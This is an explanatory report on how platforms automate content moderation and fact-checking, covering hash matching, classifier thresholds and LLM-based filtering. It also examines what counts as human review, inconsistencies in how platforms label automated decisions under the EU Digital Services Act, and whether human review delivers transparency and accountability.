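# Human review of automated content moderation and automated fact-checking

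## How automated moderation and automated fact-checking work

Content moderation means deciding what may stay on an online platform. It includes the written rules, the means of enforcing them, and the penalties, which range from a warning label to reduced distribution to loss of the account. Fact-checking means finding out whether a public claim is true and publishing the answer with its evidence. Software now makes most moderation decisions on some of the largest platforms, and it can do any step of a fact-check.

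Automated moderation uses software to find, remove, demote, label or otherwise restrict users' content or accounts. Automated fact-checking uses software to do some or all of the work of choosing a claim, finding evidence and giving a verdict. Legislators and civil-society groups have responded to both by asking for human review, in which a person examines an individual decision. The information the reviewer sees depends on how the systems work.

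### Why platforms automate

The most obvious reason to automate moderation is volume. TikTok users published more than 42.2 billion videos between April and June 2026, and the company removed about 188.3 million of them, or 0.4%, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). That is roughly 460 million new videos a day. A reviewer who spent thirty seconds on each video and worked eight hours without a pause would get through 960, so watching everything would take about 480,000 reviewers. For comparison, Meta's *Detecting violations* reports over 15,000 reviewers for Facebook and Instagram.

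TikTok took down 92.7% of the removed videos within a day of posting. The Korea Times' *Inside TikTok's transparency center* (2026) reported that 57.4% of the videos TikTok removed in Korea in the first quarter of 2026 had no views. A system that relied on complaints could not have caught those videos, because no one had seen them.

Cost is another reason to automate moderation. TikTok employees Wang, Shi and colleagues write in *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) that human moderation shows good judgment but is "inherently slow, expensive, and difficult to scale". Citing the Financial Times, the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), put Meta's expected savings from handing human review work to language models at billions of dollars a year.

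Reviewing also harms the people who do it. Former contract moderators for Meta in Kenya, who were paid about $1.50 an hour, reported post-traumatic stress after watching violent footage, according to *Avertisment din interiorul Meta* by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group generally wary of automated moderation, says the main benefit of automation is that it spares moderators such material. But it adds that the people who label examples to train the software face much the same material.

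### One post through moderation

When a user uploads a video, the software can first compare it with material the platform has already judged. It computes a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint of the file, and checks it against a bank of hashes from that material. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when one pixel changes, so to find near-copies the software needs a perceptual hash, which stays similar when two images look similar. In a common design, the software counts the positions at which two hashes differ and treats a small enough count as a match.

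Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, traces hash matching through YouTube's Content ID, which has looked for copyrighted material since 2007, and PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid built in 2009 to find child sexual abuse material. In 2016 several large companies announced a shared bank of hashes for terrorist content. A hash bank does not have to hold the original images, which is a large part of its appeal for abuse material. A platform that finds abuse material is likely to delete it at once, suspend or freeze the account, and send the hash to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children so that other platforms can use it.

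Matching finds only content that someone has already judged. To predict whether new content breaks a rule, platforms usually use a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) describes how developers make one. People label a large set of examples as breaking a rule or not. Training then adjusts the model's weights until its outputs fit those labels. Given a new post, the model returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the post is to break the rule. Developers can add reviewers' later decisions to the training data. The method depends heavily on the labels, and labellers often disagree about categories such as hate speech. When the policy changes, people have to relabel examples and developers have to retrain the model.

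Large language models, which learn general patterns of language from enormous bodies of text, avoid some of that work. The platform writes its rule into a prompt, the instruction that the model receives, and can change the policy by editing the prompt. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of when such a model should pass a case to a person, includes prompt templates that combine a request to classify with the text of the post and, for video, the frames, thumbnail and transcript. Broad training also gives these models a better chance of interpreting irony and slang correctly. However, they are slower and more expensive per post, which is a serious drawback at 460 million videos a day.

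TikTok's engineers dealt with the expense by putting a cheap filter in front. In the system that Wang and colleagues built, a "router" compares each new video with a bank of known risky ones and discards whatever does not resemble them. That removes 97.5% of the traffic. The remainder goes to a multimodal language model, one that handles images as well as text, which the engineers trained to answer a question about the video with a single word, yes or no. The answer becomes a score by way of a standard formula:

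p = e^Y / (e^Y + e^N)

Here Y and N are the model's raw values for "yes" and "no". Equal values give 0.5, and a Y that is 2 higher than N gives about 0.88. The system used 1.5% of the computing needed to run the language model on every video, and in a live trial on twelve kinds of violation, automatic actions rose by 41%. The router is the weak point because a harmful video unlike anything in the bank never reaches the language model. Wang and colleagues list missed detections among the system's limitations.

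### From a score to a decision

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two separate pieces of software. One predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and the other determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer. The second compares the first one's score with thresholds that the company sets. With two thresholds, which is typical, the software removes posts that score above the higher one, queues those between the two for human review, and takes no action on those below the lower one.

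A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. A post that scores 0.80 is one of 10,000 posts, 306 of which break the rule. The software gives 100 posts a score of 0.95 or more, and 96 of these break the rule. Another 100 posts score between 0.75 and 0.95, including 80 violations, and 300 score between 0.50 and 0.75, including 90 violations. The other 9,500 posts score below 0.50 and include the remaining 40 violations.

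| Automatic removal from | Human queue from | Removed by software | Of these, wrongly | Sent to people | Violations left up with no review | The post at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 100 | 4 | 400 | 40 | goes to a person |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 200 | 24 | 300 | 40 | comes down |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 100 | 4 | 100 | 130 | goes to a person |
| 0.95 | no queue | 100 | 4 | 0 | 210 | stays up |
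| 0.75 | no queue | 200 | 24 | 0 | 130 | comes down |

Every row uses the same model, and the bottom two rows have no human review. In those two, lowering the removal threshold from 0.95 to 0.75 catches 80 more violations but also removes 20 more innocent posts. A review queue eases this trade-off by sending doubtful cases to people, but it takes labour. The platform can shrink the queue by lowering the removal threshold (second row), which saves 100 reviews but multiplies wrongful removals by six, or by raising the queue threshold (third row), which saves 300 reviews but more than triples the violations that nobody looks at.

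Companies adjust how confident their filters must be before removing content. Kayyali records that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content". The right threshold also depends on the rule being enforced. Kayyali describes hate-speech classifiers that send posts to a reviewer at moderate confidence and remove them only at very high confidence.

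TikTok told The Korea Times that it removes videos automatically only when its systems are highly confident, and that misinformation, bullying and anything requiring cultural knowledge tend to go to people. Its systems can struggle to tell kombucha from alcohol, or a religious symbol from an extremist logo. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) explains that software ranks waiting cases by how widely a post is spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely a violation is. A low-severity report on a post that few people see may therefore never reach a reviewer. Meta's *How review teams work* adds that reviewers sometimes receive extra context, for instance on a slur that can be used as abuse or reclaimed with pride, and that they can pass hard cases to specialists.

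If TikTok removes the video, it notifies the user, who can appeal. The company reinstated around 6.3 million videos after successful appeals in the second quarter of 2026. Whether a person or an automated system decides an appeal depends on the platform and the penalty. Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that a person will make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

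### One claim through fact-checking

A post might say, "It is a disgrace that the city closed four of its ten libraries to pay for a stadium." *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in a research competition on automated fact-checking, lists the steps for checking such a post: detect a claim worth checking, see whether somebody has already checked it, gather evidence, verify the claim against it, and explain the verdict.

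Filtering comes first because the later steps take too many resources to run on everything. *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) defines the task as asking whether outside evidence could in principle settle a statement. The claim about the closures passes that test, but "It is a disgrace" does not. The paper's method searches Wikipedia for the people, places and organisations in the statement and gives a classifier a short summary of what it finds. This helped in several tests, by amounts that varied with the data and the model. Many checkable statements are trivial, so deciding whether one is worth checking is a separate judgment.

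A sentence can contain several claims, some of which may be true and others false. For example, "The city closed four of its ten libraries and spent the money on a stadium" makes three claims: the city had ten libraries, it closed four, and the money went to a stadium. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) has the language model split sentences like this into their separate claims.

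The software can then use claim matching, which applies an existing fact-check to other posts that make the same claim. In a typical system, a model turns each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system retrieves the nearest entries from a database of checked claims and scores whether the best candidates match the new claim. This saves much repeated work when a false story circulates in many wordings. Claim matching is riskier than matching images, because claims with similar wording, such as "closed four libraries" and "plans to close four libraries", may differ in truth.

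Meta's *How fact-checking works*, updated in April 2025, says that the company copies a fact-checker's notice to identical or almost identical posts, but generally not to posts that merely make a similar claim, because a small change in phrasing can change whether the claim is true. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, describes the same programme more loosely, as screening for "similar claims". Meta's description is probably the better guide to the policy because it is more specific and gives a reason. Meta's 2022 page on its enforcement technology shows that near-identical posts can also be difficult to handle. Its example is a misleading health headline, a screenshot of it with a menu bar along the top, and a third image in which two small word changes have made the headline accurate. A person can easily see the difference, but software can miss the screenshot if it is too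 lax or penalise the accurate version if it is too aggressive.

If nobody has checked the claim, the system retrieves evidence from the web, an encyclopaedia or official statistics. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) notes that this step assumes the evidence documents are factual, so the verdict can be no more reliable than its sources. For the claim about the libraries, a council budget would be a good source, unlike a rival politician's leaflet.

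A model then compares the claim with the evidence and returns a verdict, such as supported, refuted or not enough evidence. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) describes this as the stage that remains difficult, because it requires complex reasoning across several sources. The budget might confirm the four closures but not show where the savings went.

The last step is writing the explanation, which software can do even if it did not reach the verdict. The CheckThat! entry gives a language model a professional fact-checker's verdict and the source documents, and the model drafts an article leading to that verdict. A person can therefore decide the verdict while software writes the explanation, or the reverse.

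### Applying a rule and checking a fact

Automated moderation and automated fact-checking use much of the same software, but they deal with different kinds of question. Moderation applies a platform's own rule to a piece of content. The platform can examine the post directly and decide what the rule means where its wording is unclear. Users may find the decision unreasonable, but the platform has the authority to make it. Fact-checking assesses factual claims, such as how many libraries a city closed, and no company has the authority to decide what the facts are.

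Fact-checking compares a claim with evidence, which may not be available yet or may later be corrected. For example, a council may not have published its accounts, or it may correct them a year after publishing them. A verdict that accurately reflected the original accounts can then turn out to be wrong, even though nobody was careless. Fact-checking systems therefore need ways to withhold judgment and reopen old verdicts, which are much less useful for enforcing a rule against nudity.

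Knowing that a claim is false is also not enough to decide whether to penalise a post. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, complained that TikTok had given it a strike for content made to highlight misinformation. The charity says in *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* that its appeal failed without a meaningful explanation. If that account is right, a better fact-check of the claim would not have helped, because the mistake was about how the post used the claim. Some rules also require a judgment about harm. Meta removes misinformation that contributes to a risk of imminent violence or physical harm, so enforcing the rule requires deciding both whether a claim is false and whether it contributes to that risk.

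### When a verdict demotes a post

Moderation and fact-checking overlap when a platform acts on a fact-checking verdict. Meta's fact-checking programme outside the United States is the clearest example. In the United States, Meta has moved to Community Notes, which users write and rate. As of September 2026, the programme paid more than 80 news organisations working in over 26 languages, according to the AFP report *Que sont les "notes de la communauté"* on Boursorama. The fact-checkers do their research independently of Meta and choose a rating, and Meta decides how to treat the post based on that rating.

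Content rated "False" or "Altered" gets a label and a drastic cut in distribution, while content rated "Partly False" gets a label and a smaller cut. "Missing Context" generally adds only a label, and "Satire" and "True" carry no restriction. Pages and accounts that repeatedly share content rated "False" or "Altered" can temporarily lose recommendations and advertising income. Matching software applies the same label and cut in distribution to near-identical copies, so one person's rating can restrict many posts that person never saw.

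Software can also act before fact-checkers reach a verdict. Meta's systems use signals such as users' reports and comments expressing disbelief to predict which posts are likely to be misinformation, and send those posts to fact-checkers. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* states that such a post may temporarily appear lower in the feed while it waits for review. A post that is moved down loses readers because of a software prediction, even though people decide the programme's ratings.

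## When a decision counts as automated and when as human

Before Facebook temporarily demotes a suspected falsehood, users report the post and engineers train the model that scores it. A fact-checker may rate it the next day. But nobody decides to demote that particular post, so whether the demotion counts as human or automated depends on which of these people's involvement counts.

In its widest sense, human involvement is any part a person plays in an automated decision system. Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, finds that people exercise control at every step of building such a system, from choosing the data to testing and tuning. The wide sense is therefore nearly useless for classifying decisions, because it would count every removal on every platform as a human one.

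### The positions a person can occupy

The positions differ in what the person examines and what that person can do about a single post.

| Position | What the person examines | Power over one post |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller of training data | Old examples | None directly, though the labels shape later scores |
| Author of rules | A policy, a prompt or a threshold | None individually, because the rule applies to every post |
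| Decider of each case ("in the loop") | The post, before any action | Can allow or restrict it |
| Monitor ("on the loop") | The running system | Can intervene, but most posts pass unseen |
| Holder of overall control ("in command") | Whether, where and how to use the system | Rarely any, short of changing or withdrawing the system |
| Reviewer on appeal | The post, after a user complains | Can reverse the restriction, but not restore lost time |
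| Auditor of samples | A selection of past decisions | Usually none, though the findings can change the system |

An expert group advising the European Commission used the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in command" together in its 2019 ethics guidelines. Writers on weapons also use the first two. A person in the loop approves each target, while a person on the loop watches a weapon that picks its own targets and can intervene to stop it. On a platform, the person in the loop is the reviewer working through a queue of doubtful posts. The person on the loop might notice that removals in Tamil have tripled overnight and switch the classifier off. Mark Zuckerberg acted as the person in command when he announced that Meta would make its filters more cautious.

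Deciders and appeal reviewers do human review, because they examine particular decisions. Monitors and those in command exercise human oversight, which means supervising the system as a whole without examining every decision. Auditors do some of both, since they read individual cases to judge the system. Labellers and rule authors are involved, but in those roles they neither review nor oversee.

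People in several of these positions may review the same post. In 2023 a Pakistani politician called in parliament for public officials to be hanged, and a news outlet posted a video of the speech on Facebook. Meta's software flagged the video 45 times. One reviewer found a violation, but another reviewer, and later policy specialists, found none. In 2024 Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created to rule on contested cases, agreed that the video could stay on Facebook.

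A restriction counts as a human decision if a person examined the post before the restriction took effect and could have decided against it. It counts as automated if the software's output was sufficient on its own, no matter who built the software or who hears the appeal. An appeal reviewer who upholds an automated removal makes a second decision, which may well be human, but the first decision is still automated. Detection needs a separate label because software may remove a post that a user reported, or flag a post that a person then removes.

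*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) makes nearly the same distinction. It counts a human as in the loop only where software sorts the cases first and a person then has meaningful influence over particular ones. It excludes coding, product design and the supervision of training because it focuses on what happens to the person affected. Its definition is looser in that it counts moving a case up a queue as influence. The stricter definition works better for moderation because someone who only reorders a queue has not judged any of the posts in it.

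### Quasi-automation

A person can have the formal power to decide and still contribute nothing to the decision. Wagner (2019) calls this quasi-automation in *Liable, but Not in Control*. The system is fully automated except for a person who rubber-stamps the result. He finds this in partly self-driving cars, border searches and Facebook's outsourced moderation.

Wagner offers seven criteria for judging whether a decision counts as automated or human. Four concern the reviewer's working conditions: enough time for the task, suitable qualifications, psychological and other support, and access to all the relevant information. Another is adaptation, meaning whether the reviewer has to fit the system or the system serves the reviewer. A sixth is liability, because if a person bears heavy legal responsibility for failures, Wagner thinks the organisation is more likely to have put them there to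 take the blame. The last is agency, meaning that the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome and regularly does so.

These are matters of degree, and Wagner sets no cut-off. The agency criterion also needs care, since a reviewer may agree with the software because it is right. If the software is correct in 99% of the cases it sends for confirmation, a perfect reviewer will disagree about once in a hundred cases. That reviewer has a 13% chance (0.99 to the power of 200) of agreeing in all of 200 cases, which is the same record as someone who clicks "approve" every time. Over 1,000 cases that chance falls to about 4 in 100,000, so the two become easy to tell apart. A low rate of disagreement is therefore evidence of rubber-stamping only if there are enough cases and somebody has an independent estimate of how often the software errs.

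Wagner's account of Facebook relies on press and academic reports, mostly from 2012 to 2018, that described badly paid contractors reviewing thousands of items a day, with a few seconds for each. At 2,000 items, an eight-hour shift allows about 14 seconds per item. Wagner suspects that Facebook employed these people partly to give the impression that humans were in control. He may be right, but he also mentions a more ordinary explanation, that software could not yet do the work. The reports of haste are better evidence of quasi-automation than any guess about the company's motives.

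### Hard cases

A removal is automated when software matches a post to something a person once judged and nobody reviews the post itself. For example, a moderator adds a terrorist group's execution video to a shared bank of hashes. Two years later, a journalist posts part of it in a report on the group, and the software finds a match and removes the report. A person judged the original, possibly at a different company, but nobody judged the journalist's use of it. This matters a good deal when the rule makes exceptions for news or condemnation, but little for child sexual abuse material, where a true copy breaks the rule whoever posts it.

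When Meta's software copies a fact-checker's rating to thousands of near-identical posts, the verdict on the claim is human, but each further label and cut in distribution is automated. Distinguishing the two helps trace mistakes. If the fact-checker was wrong, every copy carries the error, and a single correction can fix them all. Asking the fact-checker to review the original again would not help if the matching software was wrong, because the verdict may be sound but concern a different claim.

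Speed alone does not determine whether a decision counts as human, which is presumably why Wagner measures time in relation to the task. A few seconds are enough to recognise an explicit photograph, but not to judge a ten-minute video or a reply that could be either a threat or a joke between friends. A reviewer who approves all of these in a few seconds each is making human decisions about the photographs and quasi-automated ones about the rest.

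A removal is automated if the person involved only set the threshold. In the hypothetical example of the 10,000 posts, lowering the removal threshold brought down the post that scored 0.80. Whoever lowered it caused that removal and greatly influenced how many posts were removed overall, but never saw or judged the post. Wagner describes a similar case in border searches, where software estimates the probability that each air passenger is a criminal and police officers choose the level above which to search people. If an officer then cannot realistically ignore a particular hit, Wagner argues, the search is quasi-automated. His evidence on that last point is thin, since it comes partly from conversations with people who know the field.

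**A decision that a language model drafts and a person signs** is the hardest of the five to classify, because the signed document looks the same whether or not the person thought about it. When a fact-checker reaches a verdict and a model then writes the article, the verdict is human. When the model first proposes "remove for hate speech" and gives fluent reasons, the classification depends on whether the moderator opened the post, could see the surrounding conversation and the rule, and could reject the draft as easily as accept it. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a written justification, the design favours accepting the draft. Even a moderator with time and authority may defer to a wrong draft, a tendency known as automation bias.

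### Conflicting labels in Europe

These distinctions matter in practice because platforms in the European Union have to classify their own decisions. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation of online intermediaries, requires a platform to send a statement of reasons to any user whose content or account it restricts. Platforms also submit a version without personal data to the public DSA Transparency Database, where they mark each decision as fully, partially or not automated. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) examines the 35 attributes of the database's form. They include a separate flag for automated detection and a required free-text entry for the facts and circumstances, but nothing that would let an outsider reconstruct the decision. The paper does not call this a defect, since the database has to exclude personal data and the statement sent to the user can contain more. Still,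 outsiders have to trust the platform's automation label.

They can at least compare it with the totals in the same platform's periodic reports, which the DSA also requires. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes this comparison for eight large platforms, using all 630 million statements that the platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 and their reports for the same six months.

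Meta submitted about 184 million statements for Facebook and 53 million for Instagram and classed none of them as fully automated, but its reports described extensive automated moderation on both platforms. When Trujillo and colleagues counted partially and fully automated decisions together, for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, the figures from Facebook's statements and reports were fairly close. Much of the discrepancy for Facebook may therefore be about how to distinguish partially from fully automated decisions.

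Pinterest marked 99% of its 169 million statements as non-automated detection followed by a partially automated decision, but its report gave very high levels of solely automated moderation. Taken literally, the statements would mean that people found about 920,000 offending items a day. The matching case suggests a possible explanation, though nothing in the published data confirms it. A person may judge one image and software then remove every copy, with the team filling in the database attributing the removals to the person and the team writing the report attributing them to the software.

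X marked nearly all of its statements as non-automated, although it had acted on practically all of the content the day it was posted. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. Two reviewers could handle the volume at thirty seconds per statement, since 220,000 statements in six months is about 1,200 a day. A person can also easily act on a post within a day, but it is suspicious that this happened almost every time, given that X attributes these actions to notices, which somebody has to write first. X's statements also cover only illegal content. The database has no statements for another 20.9 million actions, listed in X's report, that X took on its own initiative under its own rules.

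Missing statements cannot explain every mismatch. For advertisements on YouTube, the two sources nearly agree on the number of own-initiative actions (49.0 million in the database and 48.3 million in the report) but disagree widely on the share that involved automation. Trujillo and colleagues measured that disagreement with Cohen's h, a standard measure of the distance between two proportions:

h = |2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂|

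The measure of the difference between two shares runs from 0 when they are equal to about 3.14 when one is zero and the other is 100%. For YouTube's advertisements it was 1.5, roughly the difference between 25% and 91%. Because the totals in the two sources were so close, the most likely explanation is that Google applied the automation labels differently in each. TikTok, by contrast, processed 91% of its statements fully automatically, and its report showed a fairly similar pattern for own-initiative actions.

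Trujillo and colleagues say their comparison cannot establish what causes a mismatch or which source is more accurate. It would also miss anything a platform left out of both. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) had already described the contradictions at X, Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission has since imposed common templates for the reports, starting with the second half of 2025, but the contradictions remain. Common templates do not help much if each company defines "solely automated" differently, so Trujillo and colleagues ask for explicit definitions.

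Tessa and colleagues propose a further check, in which regulators or approved researchers would compare the statements with the platform's original data. This would work for most fields, but it would work for the automation label only if the platform had logged whether a person opened the case.

People can mistake automated decisions for human ones or human decisions for automated ones, and the consequences differ. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues distinguish "skeuomorphic humanity", where a person seems to decide but software has full control, from "faux automation", where a system looks automatic but people do the work out of sight. In the first case, a user may appeal to the judgment of a moderator who never existed. In the second, the public may believe that software can already do a job that still needs people. A company can also benefit from calling a decision human, because some legal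 protections apply only to decisions that are "solely automated". Wagner warns that companies could avoid these protections by adding a nominal reviewer.

### Delay as outside evidence

Researchers can look for human work on Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, without relying on the platform's description, because its moderation service publishes every label it attaches to a post, with a timestamp. Labels such as "porn" or "rude" can hide a post, put a warning over it or remove it. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected the labels for 2025, retrieved the posts behind 10.7 million of them and measured the time between posting and labelling. They reasoned that labels applied in large numbers within seconds are probably automatic, while delays of hours or days suggest that people applied them.

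| Label | Median delay | Middle half of delays | 95% labelled within | Manual share, according to Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 5.5 seconds | 2.8 to 9.8 seconds | 55 seconds | low |
| Nudity | 8.1 seconds | 4.6 to 34 seconds | 32 days | 18% |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 5.7 to 19 seconds | 10 days | 8% |
| Takedown | 8.5 hours | 7.3 to 9.7 hours | 14 days | not compared |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 1.4 to 15.7 days | 52 days | applied manually |
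| Intolerant | 13 days | 4 to 47 days | 80 days | applied manually |
| Sexual-figurative | 10.8 days | 1.3 to 43 days | 151 days | 0% |

The delays mostly fit Bluesky's transparency report for 2025. For example, at least three quarters of nudity labels arrived within about half a minute and at least one in twenty took a month or more, as one would expect if people applied 18% of them. The exception is "sexual-figurative", a label for drawn or animated erotic art, which Bluesky listed as 0% manual despite a median delay of almost eleven days. Singh and colleagues found an explanation in Bluesky's report for 2024, which said that Bluesky had mostly applied this label after artists appealed against an automatic one, so a person was involved. The explanation is convincing, although it comes from the previous year's report.

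Short delays are the stronger evidence, because nobody can find, open and judge a new post in 5.5 seconds, let alone do so for seven million posts. A platform that called such decisions manual would need to justify that label.

Long delays are much weaker evidence, because software can also be slow. Singh and colleagues noticed that posts with link previews often waited longer for an automatic label, since the system first had to fetch material from another site. They count the takedown label among those with more human oversight, but this is doubtful. Half of the takedowns fell within a window of less than two and a half hours, and only 31,129 of the 210,516 posts with that label were unique. A moderator may have judged one spam message and software removed the copies, or a scheduled job may have removed them all with no moderator involved. Applying the method to other platforms also requires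 other evidence. Pinterest's median delay between the creation of content and the decision was 372 days, which would suggest a great deal of human work, yet Pinterest describes its moderation as overwhelmingly automated in its own report.

Outsiders also cannot use the delay between a post and its label to distinguish human review from quasi-automation, because the delay includes the time the post spends waiting. A "rude" label that appears after eight days may follow ten minutes of thought or a two-second click. To tell which, an outsider would need to know when the moderator opened the post, what else was on the screen, and when the moderator decided, but Bluesky's public stream doesn't include this information.

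## Why human review is said to make platforms transparent and accountable

Supporters of human review tend to promise transparency and accountability together. They expect human reviewers to fill gaps such as the one at Bluesky, which publishes every label it applies, though outsiders still cannot tell whether a moderator thought about a given post. Transparency and accountability differ from each other and from explanation and contestability.

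A platform is transparent when outsiders can get the information they need to tell how it made its decisions and how good they are. An explanation gives the affected person the reasons for one decision. The decision is contestable if that person can challenge it and has a real chance of changing it. A platform is accountable when it has a duty to explain its decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences.

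Suppose a nurse posts a photograph showing how to check a breast for lumps. The platform's nudity rule exempts medical images, but its software removes the photograph anyway. If the platform publishes its error rate for every rule and a sample of removed posts, it is transparent, and a researcher can discover that the nudity classifier does badly on medical images. The nurse may still get no notice and have no way to complain. If the platform instead cites the nudity rule and tells her that the photograph shows a bare breast, she has only an explanation. If she gets only a "disagree" button, and the photograph reappears two days later with no reason given, the decision was contestable but unexplained. If a regulator demands the file in confidence, concludes that the company tested its classifier carelessly, and fines it, the company has been held accountable, but only the regulator receives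 an explanation, and neither the nurse nor the public hears about the case.

Human review most directly affects contestability, because a reviewer can reverse the decision and restore the photograph. Several more steps are needed before review makes a platform accountable.

### The argument in steps

1. A person can see errors that the machine cannot. (Empirical.)
2. Review produces reasons for the decision. (Empirical, and dependent on what the platform asks reviewers to record.)
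3. Those reasons reach someone able to judge them. (Empirical, though a law can require it.)
4. That judge can impose a correction or a cost. (A legal question about powers, and an empirical one about their use.)
5. Therefore, required review improves accountability. (The conclusion.)

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the usual reasons for thinking that people notice things software misses. People have tacit knowledge that is hard to code, can bend a rule when circumstances call for it, and can handle cases they have never met. A driver will steer around a kangaroo at night even if she has never seen one. Similarly, a moderator who reads the nurse's caption can easily recognise a medical image. Language models that read the caption along with the image have probably narrowed this gap, so the assumption that people notice more needs testing for each system.

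Michigan's unemployment agency provides an example from outside content moderation. It used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations made with no human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers probably helped, unless their cases were easier to begin with, but nearly half of the accusations they reviewed were still false.

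The premise is weaker for fact-checking, because a reviewer cannot tell from the post alone whether the city closed four libraries. Without evidence and the time to read it, the reviewer may do no better than the software.

Moderators also may not give reasons unless somebody asks for them. A moderator who reviews the nurse's photograph and only clicks "uphold" leaves no reasons for anyone to assess later. If the moderator does write a note, it may stay in an internal log. The nurse could judge the reasons because she knows what the photograph was for, but she cannot penalise the platform. A court or regulator can penalise it, but may never see the note. The company's appeals team can restore the photograph, but has little interest in punishing its employer.

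Even if all of this goes well, the conclusion holds only if required review does more for accountability than the same reviewers could do with their limited time in other ways, such as auditing samples. Transparency is also missing from the argument. A company can answer to a regulator by giving its reasons in confidence, without telling the public anything.

### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who put a human in the loop rarely say what the human is for. They list nine possible roles, and one person may fill several.

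| Role | What the person might do in moderation | Does it bring transparency? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Restore the nurse's photograph | Only if the platform publishes how often reviewers reverse the software, and why |
| Resilience | Take over when a classifier breaks down | No |
| Justificatory | Tell the nurse why the photograph came down | To her, yes; to outsiders, only if the platform publishes the reasons |
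| Dignitary | Give the user a person's attention | No |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility for the removal | It shows who answers for the decision, but not how it came about |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody has done something about automation | No, and it can mislead |
| Friction | Slow removals down | No |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | No |
| Interface | Enter a complaint and relay the result in plain language | A little, depending on what the person knows |

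In a corrective role, a reviewer may fix a plain mistake, adjust a result that is right in general but wrong in the circumstances, or counteract bias. Bias is hard to correct one case at a time, because a moderator who sees a single wrongly removed post in Arabic cannot tell whether the classifier errs more often in Arabic than in Hebrew.

The justificatory role comes closest to providing transparency, though Crootof and colleagues claim only that it may provide some. The nurse's explanation reaches one person. Outsiders learn how good the decisions are when the platform collects and publishes thousands of explanations and reversals. This requires a reporting duty, which a legislature could impose with or without requiring human review.

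The roles also require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs to understand how the software reached them, but need not be able to change them. Someone there to take the blame needs neither. A law that requires "a human" without specifying the role therefore lets a company choose the cheapest role.

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman apply six of the roles to moderation in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024). They reject preserving jobs as a reason for human review because moderators' working conditions are so bad, and they doubt that a quick look by a badly paid worker in a distant country does much for a user's dignity. They also see less need for a human to bear responsibility, since the Digital Services Act already regulates platforms' liability.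 The three remaining roles are correcting decisions, justifying them and making them comprehensible. Griffin and Stallman are probably right about dignity when the dispute is over a hidden comment. Losing a whole account is more serious, and they too want the user to be able to reach a person in that case.

### The 2019 study for the European Parliament

In *Regulating disinformation with artificial intelligence*, Marsden and Meyer (2019) made the case for human review to the European Parliament shortly before that year's elections. The Parliament's science and technology panel had asked for a study of automated content recognition (software that identifies suspected disinformation or fake accounts) and its effects on free expression.

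They worried mainly about wrongful removal, because recognising disinformation often depends on cultural cues that they expected software to misread. They advised against any regulation that would encourage more automated moderation "without strong human review and appeal processes". They also wanted independent appeals and audits, detailed public policies, notice to users and regular reports, with these protections covering automated removals too.

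Marsden and Meyer regarded transparency and explanation as a small first step. They suggested replication, in which an auditor runs the same data through the version of the algorithm used at the time and checks that it gives the same result. This would show what the software did even if nobody had reviewed the decision, so much of the transparency in their scheme does not depend on human review.

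They are less clear about when a person should step in. In one passage, they accept that platforms may suspend bot accounts in bulk, with a right of appeal and an audit of the process. Later, they propose, as a possible principle for a regulator, that a platform should suspend no account without human intervention to correct mistaken identification as a bot. This could mean that a person must check every suspension beforehand, or only that a person must be available to undo it. Checking every suspension would require far more labour on a large platform.

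They also give little evidence that people would catch the errors. They show that software makes mistakes, citing, for example, false-news detectors from 2018 that were only 76% accurate, a figure now badly out of date. They say less about whether reviewers would do better, and some of what they say is discouraging. Platforms subcontract the work to low-paid people who may not know the culture they are judging and who feel pressure to remove more. Marsden and Meyer suggest measuring how much legitimate content a platform restores after appeals, which might at least make wrongful removals more embarrassing for the platform.

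Two sets of proposals from 2018 emphasised different steps of the argument. David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, recommended a "social media council" that would hear appeals from across the industry and work on limiting the effects of AI on free expression. Kritikos, who managed the study for the Parliament, calls Kaye's report the first from the UN to examine the regulation of what users post. In the Santa Clara Principles, civil-society groups and academics asked the companies to publish numbers, give notice and allow appeals. Under Kaye's proposal an outside body would judge the companies' decisions, whereas under the Principles each company would mostly judge its own.

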